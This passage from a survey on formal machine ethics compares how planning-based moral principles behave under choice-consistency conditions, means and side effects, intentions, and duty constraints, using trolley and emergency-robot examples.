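Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. The program puts all three treatments under one rule about giving uncertain cures, adds up their scores and forbids them only if the total is negative. When the treatments are scored by helpfulness, the total is 20. If the doctor had a fourth treatment with a score of −30, the total would be −10 and the program would forbid all four, including Gamma. Rule utilitarians usually compare a rule with alternative rules, but this program does not.

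Limarga and colleagues trace "hedonism" to the principle that forbids actions doing more harm than good. The program's version of this principle permits an action whose good and bad effects cancel out, while "hedonism" forbids a plan that leaves goodness unchanged. The same difference between ≥ and > ruled out every evacuation in the burning building.

Berreby and colleagues also concluded from their program that some principles compare an action with its alternatives, while others judge it by itself. Limarga and colleagues' independence property makes this distinction exact and separates utilitarianism from "hedonism." Berreby and colleagues add that principles that compare actions permit exactly one, except for rule utilitarianism, which permits all or none of the actions under a rule. Ties are another exception, as in the burning building, where utilitarianism permits as many as five plans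 because they are equally good.

### Work since 2024

Formal comparison is still uncommon. In their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues report that nearly half of the surveyed papers on systems with built-in explicit principles, rather than systems that learn from examples, contain no evaluation.

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) proposes another list of properties: consistency, optimality, robustness, convergence and alignment with human judgment. Optimality requires decisions to maximise expected utility, so it builds in a principle, much as maximal welfare does. The new idea is consistency, which requires small changes in the context to produce only proportionate changes in ethical decisions. Utilitarianism would break this requirement whenever plans tie. In the burning building, evacuating first and extinguishing first score equally on the combined goodness function, and the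 slightest extra weight on injuries would change extinguishing first from permitted to forbidden. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a small difference sometimes ought to decide the matter.

Limarga and colleagues left uncertain outcomes and deontic criteria to later work. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertain outcomes with a planner that can apply several moral theories to them. The planner is validated on a single case, in which a diabetic has lost his insulin and could steal a neighbour's. It also assesses each step of a plan, not just the end state, so it can directly count pain that a robot causes a patient, even if the pain has gone by the end. Under all five of Limarga and colleagues' principles, such pain counts only if the modeller has included a fact such as "the patient has been in pain".

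On the deontic side, *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) translates one of Immanuel Kant's moral laws into formal logic. *Principles2Plan*, by Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, two of whom have also written with Limarga, presents a prototype in which a human expert and a language model together write ethical rules for a planning problem. Rules written for each new problem come with no proofs about how they behave, so checking them for properties such as consequential equivalence and harmlessness could be more useful than checking utilitarianism, whose behaviour is already well understood.

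## Should moral permission depend on which other options exist?

Breaking down a door to rescue someone may be right if the door is locked, and wrong if the key is hanging beside it. Most of the five principles that Limarga and colleagues formalised allow for this, and only "hedonism" gives a plan the same verdict whatever the other options are. But some ways of depending on other options look like mistakes. If a robot may carry a patient downstairs, it would be odd for it to lose that permission because someone had removed a worse option, such as dragging her.

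A *choice condition* limits how the set of permitted options may change when the available options change. Limarga and colleagues took seven such conditions from Lindström's *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, which studies conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety can fly, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Lindström models such reasoning with a function that selects the most plausible states of the world from a set, and takes most of the conditions from economists' theories of choice.

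Let P(M) be the set of options permitted on menu M, and let N be another menu. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "the overlap of", and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency preservation | If M ≠ ∅, then P(M) ≠ ∅ | Something is always permitted | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | P(P(M)) = P(M) | Applying the function again to the permitted options changes nothing | All five |
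| Cut | If P(M) ⊆ N ⊆ M, then P(M) ⊆ P(N) | Deleting forbidden options never makes a permitted option forbidden | All five |
| Aizerman | If P(M) ⊆ N ⊆ M, then P(N) ⊆ P(M) | Deleting forbidden options never makes another forbidden option permitted | Utilitarianism, "hedonism" |
| Chernoff | If N ⊆ M, then P(M) ∩ N ⊆ P(N) | Deleting options of any kind never makes a permitted option forbidden | All five |
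| Sen | If P(M) ∩ P(N) ≠ ∅, then P(M ∩ N) ⊆ P(M) ∩ P(N) | If two menus have a permitted option in common, any option permitted on their overlap is permitted on both | All five |
| Arrow | If N ⊆ M and P(M) ∩ N ≠ ∅, then P(N) = P(M) ∩ N | If a permitted option survives a deletion, every other survivor keeps its status | All five |

The last two conditions carry the names of the economists Amartya Sen and Kenneth Arrow.

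Some of the results in the table follow from others. Lindström proves that Chernoff implies Cut, that Cut implies Iteration, and that Arrow is equivalent to Chernoff and Sen together. A principle that meets Arrow therefore also meets Chernoff, Sen, Cut and Iteration. If it meets consistency preservation as well, it also meets Aizerman, which is how utilitarianism meets all seven conditions. The principles differ only on consistency preservation and Aizerman.

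Chernoff and Sen are natural requirements for choosing whatever ranks highest on a fixed scale. If the world's tallest tower is in Dubai, it is also the tallest tower in Dubai, as Chernoff requires. If two towers tie as Dubai's tallest and one of them is the tallest in the world, the other is too, as Sen requires. It is less clear that moral permission depends on a fixed scale, as being tallest does.

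### Must something always be permitted?

An election has to fill the office, so a voting rule that sometimes elects nobody is defective. The case for consistency preservation is just as strong in Lindström's logic, because selecting no states would correspond to inferring a contradiction from consistent premises.

In ethics, it can make sense for no option to be permitted. On one common definition, a moral dilemma is a situation in which every option is wrong. Suppose a hospital has promised its last free bed to two patients. Consistency preservation requires that something always be permitted, so at least one way of breaking a promise must be permitted here. The condition therefore rules out dilemmas by definition. There may indeed be none, and utilitarians usually think so because on their view the least bad option is right. But that is a claim in moral philosophy that needs an argument,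 and a designer who adopts the condition as a formality assumes the claim without one. Limarga and colleagues accept that the condition is less compelling for permissibility than for choice.

When no option is permitted, a fallback rule can select one without classifying it as permitted. If the hospital's software records that breaking a promise was wrong, even though the fallback rule selected it, the staff know that they owe someone an apology and should stop promising the same bed to more than one patient.

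Even utilitarianism guarantees a permissible plan only if every set of available plans has a best one. If a robot could always do a little more good by working one more hour, without limit, no plan would be best and utilitarianism would permit none.

### Deleting forbidden plans

All three harm principles fail the Aizerman condition. Limarga and colleagues explain this by noting that a larger menu may include harm-reducing plans that a smaller one lacks. This explanation is incomplete, because Aizerman applies only when the smaller menu keeps every plan that was permitted on the larger one. Their result for the Arrow condition can be used to determine exactly when the failure occurs.

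1. Aizerman applies to a smaller menu N only if N contains everything in P(M).
2. If P(M) contains at least one plan, that plan is also in N. Arrow then applies, so P(N) = P(M) and Aizerman holds.
3. Aizerman can therefore fail only when P(M) is empty, in which case it requires P(N) to be empty for every smaller menu N.

The harm principles never meet that last requirement. When a menu has only one plan, all of that plan's harms are unavoidable, so each harm principle permits it. The harm principles therefore fail Aizerman on exactly those menus where they permit nothing. "Hedonism" also permits nothing on menus where no plan improves on the starting state, but it meets the requirement because none of the plans left after a deletion would improve on that state either.

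The burning building is one of these menus. If injuries and fire damage both count, harm avoidance permits none of the 15 plans, but it does permit some of them on smaller menus:

| Plans on the menu | Unavoidable harms | Plans permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | None | None |
| The 10 that do not start with evacuation | Injuries | Extinguish first |
| The 10 that do not start with extinguishing | Fire damage | Evacuate first |
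| The 5 that start with the call | Injuries and fire damage | Call first |

If the robot cannot evacuate anyone because the stairs have collapsed, it makes sense to permit it to fight the fire first, since people will get hurt whatever it does. But plans can be missing for worse reasons, such as the planning software running out of time before it finds them or discarding forbidden plans early to save memory. Evacuating first is forbidden when all plans are available, so the software may discard the plans that start with it. The robot is then permitted to fight the fire while people get hurt. If the software also discards the plans that start with extinguishing, the robot is permitted to start with the call, which leads to both harms.

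Dividing the work causes similar trouble. Lindström discusses path independence, a condition that allows a chooser to split a menu into parts, filter each part, and then filter the survivors together without affecting the result. For functions defined on every possible menu, it is equivalent to the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions together. A designer would like to have it because the number of plans grows quickly with the number of actions, but harm avoidance is not path independent. If one processor filters the ten plans that start with evacuating or extinguishing, and another filters the five that start with the call, none of the ten survives but all of the five do, and those five also survive the final round.

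Utilitarianism also gives bad results when good plans are missing, since it then permits the best plan available. But it is safe to discard the plans it forbids. A designer could make this safe for the harm principles too, by working out which harms are unavoidable before discarding any plans. The robot would still depend on its planner to find the evacuation plans.

### One child or both

Some cases in moral philosophy challenge the conditions that all five principles meet. *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an ‘all or nothing’ problem* retells one by the philosopher Joe Horton, in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. An observer can do nothing, save one child by letting their own arms be crushed, or save both children with the same injury. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving both would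 require no greater sacrifice.

If the second child is out of reach, saving the first is permissible, and heroic. So deleting the option of saving both makes a forbidden option permitted. This violates the Arrow and Sen conditions, because doing nothing is permitted on the larger menu and is still available after the deletion, so saving one child should have stayed forbidden. It does not violate Chernoff, because no permitted option becomes forbidden, or Aizerman, because the deleted option was permitted.

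If the permitted options are always the highest-ranked ones, no fixed ranking of the three options gives these verdicts. On the smaller menu, doing nothing and saving one child are both permitted, so they must rank equally. On the larger menu, doing nothing is permitted, so no option ranks above it. Saving one child ranks equally with doing nothing, so it would have to be permitted too, contrary to the verdict.

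Horton thought that holding both judgments might be a problem because they seem to imply that one ought to save neither child rather than save only one. This would discourage a person who is willing to save one but will not save both. Horton's solution is that people who are willing to make the sacrifice cannot use its size as an excuse, so they ought to save both. On this view, willing people must save as many children as they can on either menu, so the conflict with Arrow disappears for them but remains for unwilling people.

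*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) raises two difficulties for this view. It would imply that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond their duty, since their willingness would have made the act a duty. It would also imply that people who are unwilling to help are required to do less. The paper instead keeps both judgments and adds a *conditional permission* to save one child if you are not going to save both. It supports this with a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred plus another child's foot. Pressing either one drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. It would be absurd to tell someone who will not press the second button that they ought to let the hundred die.

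A programmer who implements conditional permissions should apply the permissibility function to everything the agent could do, including options it is not going to take. Someone who is not going to refrain from murder ought to murder gently rather than brutally, as the paper notes, but this does not make a gentle murder permissible. If the function ignored options the agent was not going to take, the agent could remove options by refusing them, and the harm principles would permit it to do almost anything.

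Horton's case may also apply less to machines than to people. If a robot's arms are cheap to replace, their loss does not justify doing nothing. The robot must save both children if it can, and one if it can save only one. Arrow's and Sen's conditions both allow this, because saving both is the only permitted option on the larger menu and is missing from the smaller one. The conflict could return if losing the arms harmed a person, such as an owner who depends on the robot for care.

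### A lesser harm in place of a greater one

Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, discusses a problem that Frances Kamm discovered. A runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and the agent may be able to save them by harming a bystander. Most people find these verdicts plausible:

| Ways to save the five | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto the bystander, who dies | Turning is permitted |
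| Hurl the bystander at the trolley, which paralyses them | Hurling is forbidden |
| Either of these | Hurling is permitted, turning is forbidden |

The usual explanation of the first two verdicts is that turning the trolley kills the bystander as a side effect, while hurling the bystander uses their body as a means. But when both are possible, it seems better to paralyse the bystander by hurling them than to kill them by turning the trolley. Kamm calls this *secondary permissibility*: a harm that would otherwise be forbidden becomes permitted when it replaces a greater harm to the same person that would have been permitted.

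These verdicts violate Chernoff because hurling is permitted when the agent can turn the trolley but forbidden when it can't. They also violate Cut because turning was itself forbidden on the larger menu. If doing nothing is permitted on both menus, they violate Iteration and Sen too. A robot that applied these verdicts twice would first rule out turning. With that option gone, it would then rule out hurling and let five people die.

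The verdicts in the table satisfy only consistency preservation and Aizerman, the only two conditions that any of the five principles violate. Since all five principles satisfy Chernoff, none of them can produce these verdicts unless the modeller lets the goodness or harmfulness of a plan depend on the menu of options. The bystander is the one who loses out here, so it doesn't matter that a robot might have nothing of its own to lose.

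Philosophers disagree about whether hurling becomes permitted, and why. One explanation is that a harm must normally be proportionate to the good it achieves, but a disproportionate harm is acceptable if it replaces a larger, proportionate one. Pummer objects that using someone's body still requires something like their consent. The bystander might give what Pummer calls *contrastive consent*, saying in effect, "Don't harm me, but if you are going to, hurl me." If the bystander refuses even this, hurling remains forbidden and turning remains permitted. A single ranking with hurling at the bottom then gives all the verdicts, so none of the seven conditions is violated. If the bystander does consent, Chernoff still fails, because their consent has no effect when turning the trolley is impossible.

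Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people do not talk this way and that hurling is permissible even if the bystander says nothing. At most, it requires that the bystander not prefer being killed. Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is worse in itself than harming them as a side effect. Suppose either of two buttons will save someone from a broken toe. One carries a tiny risk of turning a trolley onto a bystander and killing them, and the other an equally tiny risk of hurling a bystander at the trolley and paralysing them. Graham thinks a conscientious person would prefer the second button. This seems right, but death is also worse than paralysis, so the example shows only that the difference between means and side effects does not outweigh the difference in harm.

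*Against substitutive harm* rejects Kamm's principle altogether, on the ground that the victims can be worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. If the paper is right, hurling is forbidden on both menus, and the case gives no reason to give up Chernoff. An evaluator who fails a procedure for violating Chernoff therefore takes a side in this dispute and would need to defend that position.

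### Can the options be redescribed?

Some exceptions to Chernoff are simpler. Out of politeness, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone can never show whether a chooser is consistent, and that we have to refer to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

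In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish this example from the one about the apple. The guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine, and the menu would have made no difference if the guest had already known it. A designer can deal with such cases by including the information in the agent's description of the situation. This does not work for the apple, because there is nothing more to learn and the norm against taking the last one refers to the menu itself. Kamm's case is like the apple example, because everyone knows all the facts and hurling is permitted only as an alternative to turning.

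A natural reply to Sen is that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options. If we describe them that way, the guest never changes their mind. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, get a similar result with a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that a norm forbids on that menu. The agent then has to choose the best remaining option according to an ordinary preference relation.

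This reply can make almost any procedure look consistent. For example, a robot might be permitted to hurl people at trolleys only when its menu has an odd number of options. If the norms forbid hurling on every menu with an even number, and we rank all the remaining options equally, the robot counts as consistent. The same method works for every permissibility function that always permits something. Bossert and Suzumura also assume that the norms leave at least one option on each menu, so a robot facing a dilemma would not fit their framework.

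Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop their own redescription and still conclude that Sen is right. Somebody has to decide which features of the menu matter, and this requires looking at the agent's reasons. But their framework suggests a more useful test than the original conditions. It records, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to choosing it. A designer could write this down in advance and then check that the robot's verdicts never differ between those menus. Hurling someone when turning is possible might count as different from hurling them when it is not, but adding an irrelevant option, such as sounding a horn that nobody will hear, would not count as a difference. The robot with the odd-numbered menus would fail. A designer whose list of relevant features was hard to defend might fail too, but critics could at least see the list.

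### Two conditions named after Arrow

Limarga and colleagues note that the Arrow condition is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. A different condition with the same name appears in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a certain short list of requirements. That voting condition requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. It applies when voters' judgments change but the options stay the same, whereas the Arrow condition in the table above applies when the menu changes but all judgments stay the same.

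Suppose five people rank plans A, B and C, and each gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice. Three rank the plans A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B wins. If the two who favour B move C to the bottom of their rankings, A has 8 points and wins, although everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before. This breaks the voting condition. But a robot that scored every plan once in this way and permitted the highest-scoring plan available would meet the choice condition, because deleting a plan would not change the scores of the others.

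A procedure can also satisfy the voting condition but violate both Chernoff and the Arrow choice condition. Suppose three people rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A robot might follow the majority when only two plans are available, and permit all three when all are available, since each loses to another. Its verdict on A and B alone depends only on how people rank those two, as the voting condition requires. But removing C makes B forbidden, because most people prefer A to B, and this violates the other two conditions.

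Blin (1976) partly blames Arrow for misunderstandings of the voting condition, and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name. The impossibility theorem relies on that condition. The seven choice conditions are compatible, since utilitarianism meets all of them whenever there is a best plan, so the theorem does not show that they conflict. Giving up the choice conditions would not avoid the theorem, because Sen extended it to social choices that need not meet any condition of internal consistency. A designer who rejected Chernoff because of Kamm's case would therefore still face an impossibility result when combining several people's rankings.

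## How are duties, prohibitions and intentions made testable?

In Kamm's trolley case, it mattered whether the harm to the bystander was a means or a side effect. Two simpler versions show why outcomes alone cannot capture this distinction. In one, the agent can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it kills one man. In the other, the agent can push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills him and stops the trolley. Either way, one person dies and five live. If the agent had both options, and the model recorded only who lives and who dies, a principle that meets consequential equivalence would have to permit both acts or neither.

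Many people think that pulling the lever is permissible and pushing the man is not. To test whether a machine distinguishes means from side effects, an evaluator needs a definition of "means" that a computer can apply.

### Means and side effects

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives such a definition for planning software. The modeller lists the facts, the agent's actions, outside events such as the trolley's advance, and the agent's goal, then gives each fact and action a moral score. In both versions of the trolley case, the five people's survival scores 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival scores 1 and his death −1. Acting therefore leads to an outcome with a total score of 4, and doing nothing leads to one with −4. The actions are scored separately, with 0 for pulling the lever and −1 for pushing the man.

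To find out whether a harm is a means, a program can then take these steps:

1. Run the plan and confirm that it reaches the goal, here that the five are alive.
2. Delete the harmful effect from one or more of the actions, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the altered plan. If it now misses the goal, the harm was a means.

If we delete the man's death from the lever case, the trolley still goes down the side track and the five people survive, so his death is a side effect. In the push case, if we delete the effect of the push, the man stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so the harm to him is a means to saving them.

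The program has to try every combination of deletions. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting the light from only one of these actions leaves the object visible, so the program must delete it from both. But if a robot presses a light switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, so the program must delete only one to show that pressing makes a difference.

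Lindner and colleagues use these tools to define six principles. For each principle, the table gives the difficulty of checking a plan and the verdicts on the trolley cases. "Do nothing" gets the same verdict in both cases.

| Principle | Permits a plan if | Pull | Push | Do nothing | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions has a negative score | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | Easy |
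| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has a higher total | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not prevent any harm present at the end | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would prevent any harm present at the end | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm present at the end is a means to the goal | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | co-NP-complete |
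| Double effect | It meets the five conditions below | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | co-NP-complete |

Double effect requires that no action is bad in itself, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, no harm is a means to a goal, and the final total is positive. The push fails two of these conditions because it is bad in itself and it uses harm as a means to a goal. The first failure only reflects the modeller's choice to give pushing a score of −1.

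The last column shows that deontic principles can take a lot of computation to apply. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions takes one pass through the plan. For the harm principles, the program has to consider combinations of actions or effects, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as in Stenseke's examples. In the co-NP-complete checks, one bad combination is enough to rule out a plan, but confirming that there is none is about as hard as the NP-hard problems that Stenseke describes. The PSPACE-complete checks are as hard as planning itself, because the program has to consider everything else the agent could have done.

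The final total in double effect also causes two problems. On the footbridge, the principle forbids standing still as well as pushing, because standing still ends at −4. Defenders of the doctrine would not expect this, since they normally use it to judge acts that cause harm. The total also includes people the plan does not affect. Suppose pulling a lever saves one man and kills five as a side effect, and the modeller adds ten people who are safe at home, each counting for 1. Pulling the lever ends at 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, so double effect permits it. The program could avoid both problems by scoring each plan against doing nothing and allowing any score of zero or more.

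Another odd verdict arises when the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a wall is about to collapse, and a robot knocks it down a minute early to reach someone trapped behind it. "Do no harm" permits this because the wall would have come down regardless, but "do no instrumental harm" forbids it because the rescue depended on knocking the wall down.

### Describing the harm

The verdict on the push also depends on how the modeller describes it. Lindner and colleagues use a single variable for the man on the footbridge, who is either on the bridge or dead on the track. A modeller could instead use separate variables for his position and his death, so that the push puts him on the track and the trolley then kills him. Deleting his death from this model would leave his body in the trolley's way, so the five would still survive. His death would therefore count as a side effect, and the push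 would pass the test against instrumental harm.

Someone who pushes the man could say that they needed only his body on the track, not his death. Few people would accept this excuse, but it is hard to write a rule that rejects it. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness.

Dennis and Fisher ran into a similar difficulty with a smart-home agent that used double effect. They expected it to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out at night. They scored people's safety at 10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. But people needed the light to see their way out, so a slightly bad effect was a means to a good one. Double effect forbids this, so the agent refused to evacuate the house. Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve the model would have missed this problem.

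They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to safety. The same reasoning excuses the push. It seems right for the electricity but wrong for the man, and the formal definition does not distinguish the two cases.

Separating out the electricity would not fully repair the simplified model as printed. The paper's version of double effect also requires at least one intended consequence with a positive score. The model lists two intended consequences, that the lights come on and that people leave the house, but gives a positive score only to people being safe. If unlisted scores are zero, the house would not evacuate people even in daylight unless safety were added to the list of intentions.

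### Reading an agent's intentions

Lindner and colleagues treat an agent's goal as its intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic that can also represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In their version of the doctrine, an act must meet five clauses:

1. The act is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some set amount.
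3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

They leave the fifth clause out of their program because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is computationally hard.

In this version of the trolley problem, the trolley threatens two people instead of five. Each death scores −1, and an action's net benefit must exceed 0.5. The programmers tell the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the program infers that the agent intends to do so. Switching the trolley to a side track with one person on it passes the first four clauses, while pushing that person in front of the trolley fails only the fourth.

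The formula for net benefit counts the effects that an act starts or ends. Read strictly, it leaves out the deaths that the act prevents, because nobody is dead yet when the agent acts. But the simulations cover each case with and without the act, and comparing the two outcomes gives the expected result of one death instead of two.

To test whether the harm is a means of saving the two people on the track, the program removes every statement that mentions the person harmed and checks whether the two still survive. Switching the trolley still saves them when nobody is on the side track, but in the footbridge case the trolley runs on if there is nobody to push. The test avoids the problem of closeness here because it removes the man's body along with his death. But it works poorly when the cause and the effect involve the same object. If someone breaks a window by hitting it with a bat, removing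 the objects involved in the blow also removes the window. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect".

Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits an agent to use a harm as a means if it does not intend the harm. Kamm proposed it for cases in which double effect forbids an act that most philosophers permit. But pushing a man in front of a trolley to stop it fails only the clause about means, so without that clause the program would permit the push. Someone who pushes the man surely intends the trolley to hit him. The program does not detect this intention because it infers intentions from the agent's duties and ignores how the agent's plan is supposed to work.

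Intentions can also differ between agents that behave identically. In one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The cars have the same options and utility function, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although nobody could tell this from how they drove. An evaluator also cannot work out intentions from utilities alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars but think it is out of reach, so they do not intend to win it.

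An evaluator needs access to the agent's intentions and prohibitions. A conventional planner provides some of this access because its goal is explicit. A complete black box provides none, and if the evaluator asks it what it intends, the test depends on an honest answer.

It is debatable whether the second car does anything impermissible. If it were forbidden to hit the dog, it would have to hit the person, which is worse. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whose view Karol Wołk discusses, distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it expresses and whether the agent deserves blame. On this view, both cars may hit the dog, and the second car's liking for hitting it is a separate fault. An evaluator who agrees could judge whether the act is permissible without knowing the car's intentions, but would still want to know them before letting the car drive near dogs when there is no emergency.

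### Deriving duties from reasons

These programs rely on someone to say which actions are bad or forbidden. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to derive duties from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent. (This is J. N. Hooker, not the Hooker who argues for rules in consequentialist ethics.) They treat an action as a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and argue that reasons that justify an action for one agent must justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. They propose three tests:

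- **Generalisation.** The agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. A customer who steals a watch because it is unguarded fails this test, because if all such customers stole watches, the shop would guard them.
- **Joint autonomy.** The action must not interfere with other people's coherent plans. If someone plans to cross a road when no cars are coming, pulling them back from an empty road interferes with their plan, but pulling them out of the way of a car does not.
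- **Utility.** Among the actions that pass the other two tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe has the most expected utility.

The first test depends on how the agent describes its reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. A rule that covers only this situation would pass, because it would rarely apply and the city would not need to crack down. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general rule that still describes the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children, the rule is to use it whenever being on time is important, which fails the test. They regard a machine's programmer as the agent, so an evaluator would have to know the reasons behind the code.

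Hooker and Kim do not discuss trolley problems, but we can apply their tests to them. Pulling the lever passes the generalisation test, since it would still save the five if everyone in that position pulled it. But Hooker and Kim count death as a violation of autonomy, and the man on the side track presumably has plans. The autonomy test therefore forbids pulling the lever, and it forbids pushing a man onto the track for the same reason. Doing nothing is permissible unless a failure to act can also interfere with the plans of the five. Hooker and Kim do not analyse interference further, so whether it can remains an open question.

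| Approach | Pull the lever | Push the man | Reason for the difference or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect, deleting the harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Only the push is bad in itself and uses harm as a means |
| Double effect, removing the victim | Permitted | Forbidden | Only the push uses harm as a means |
| Coherent reasons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Both kill someone who has plans |

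Consent could change the last row. If the track workers had all agreed in advance that anyone may divert a trolley towards the smaller group, pulling the lever would respect their autonomy, and the utility test would require it. If they had also agreed to pushing, the same would apply to the push, because whether the harm is a means makes no difference in itself.

An evaluator might count the verdict on the lever against this approach because most people disagree with it. Hooker and Kim would not accept this as evidence, since they argue that moral intuitions are inconsistent and respond to irrelevant details. Their main target is a program by Michael and Susan Anderson, which learns how to balance duties from ethicists' judgments. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would provide a small benefit, and the machine can notify a supervisor or not:

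| | Harm avoided | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The Andersons conclude that the machine should not notify anyone. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the supervisor does not violate the patient's autonomy, because it does not stop the patient from doing anything. Notifying would violate autonomy if the patient then lost privileges under a rule they had not agreed to.

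They also object to giving autonomy a numerical value. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each benefit counts for 1, violating her autonomy would have to count for −10,001 or lower to protect her, though −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. It is hard to see why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would gain from violating it.

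### Duties as limits on a planner

One way to avoid such numbers is to make a duty a limit on which plans the machine may consider. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein do this for agents that act under uncertainty. The planner looks for the best *policy*, which assigns an action to every state, among those that satisfy a moral principle. The usual alternative is to add moral penalties to the reward that the planner maximises. Svegliato and colleagues warn that small changes to these penalties can greatly change what the agent does.

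They simulated a self-driving car on three trips through a city. Each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic, and the car could drive at the speed limit or ten miles per hour above or below it. They measured the "price of morality", the largest loss in task performance, across all starting states, from following the principle. Performance here depends on travel time.

| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
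|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also stay below it in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Balance two duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| The same, with a tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| The same, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
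| Also imitate drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

Svegliato and colleagues present the first two principles as divine command theory, the next three as Ross's duties and the last two as virtue ethics, and acknowledge that these are simplified versions. "Also stay below it in heavy pedestrian traffic" and "imitate cautious drivers" reduce the car's performance by exactly the same amount because they amount to the same rule about speed, so an observer could not tell from the driving which theory the designer had in mind.

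The two duties are to drive carefully and not to hold up traffic by driving slowly when there are few pedestrians. Neglecting either incurs a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed the tolerance. Within that limit, the planner can neglect a duty to save time. When the tolerance was 9, the car sometimes sped on the first road in light pedestrian traffic, and drove at the limit there in heavy traffic. This differs from Ross's theory, in which a duty gives way to a weightier duty.

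The same thing happened in a study where seven experts in planning and robotics had to program a car that could break certain speed rules at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When they expressed this as duties with a tolerance, every car broke the rules exactly once per trip on average, the maximum allowed. When they changed the reward function instead, most of the cars broke the rules too often or were slower than necessary. Using duties also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the requirement was already stated as a tolerance.

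### What a proof about ranked rules establishes

Designers can also rank duties without giving them numbers. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) does this for an agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. In an emergency landing, the agent ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

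In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes an agent that compares two plans by ignoring the violations they share and comparing the worst remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious one is worse, and if they are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In one example, the agent turns left, which would damage the aircraft and airport equipment, because turning right would damage the aircraft and risk hitting people, and continuing would risk hitting a crewed aircraft.

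For the emergency landing, the aircraft has up to four options:

| Landing site | Violation |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Damage to property |
| Field with power lines | Damage to property |
| Field with people in it | Harm to people |

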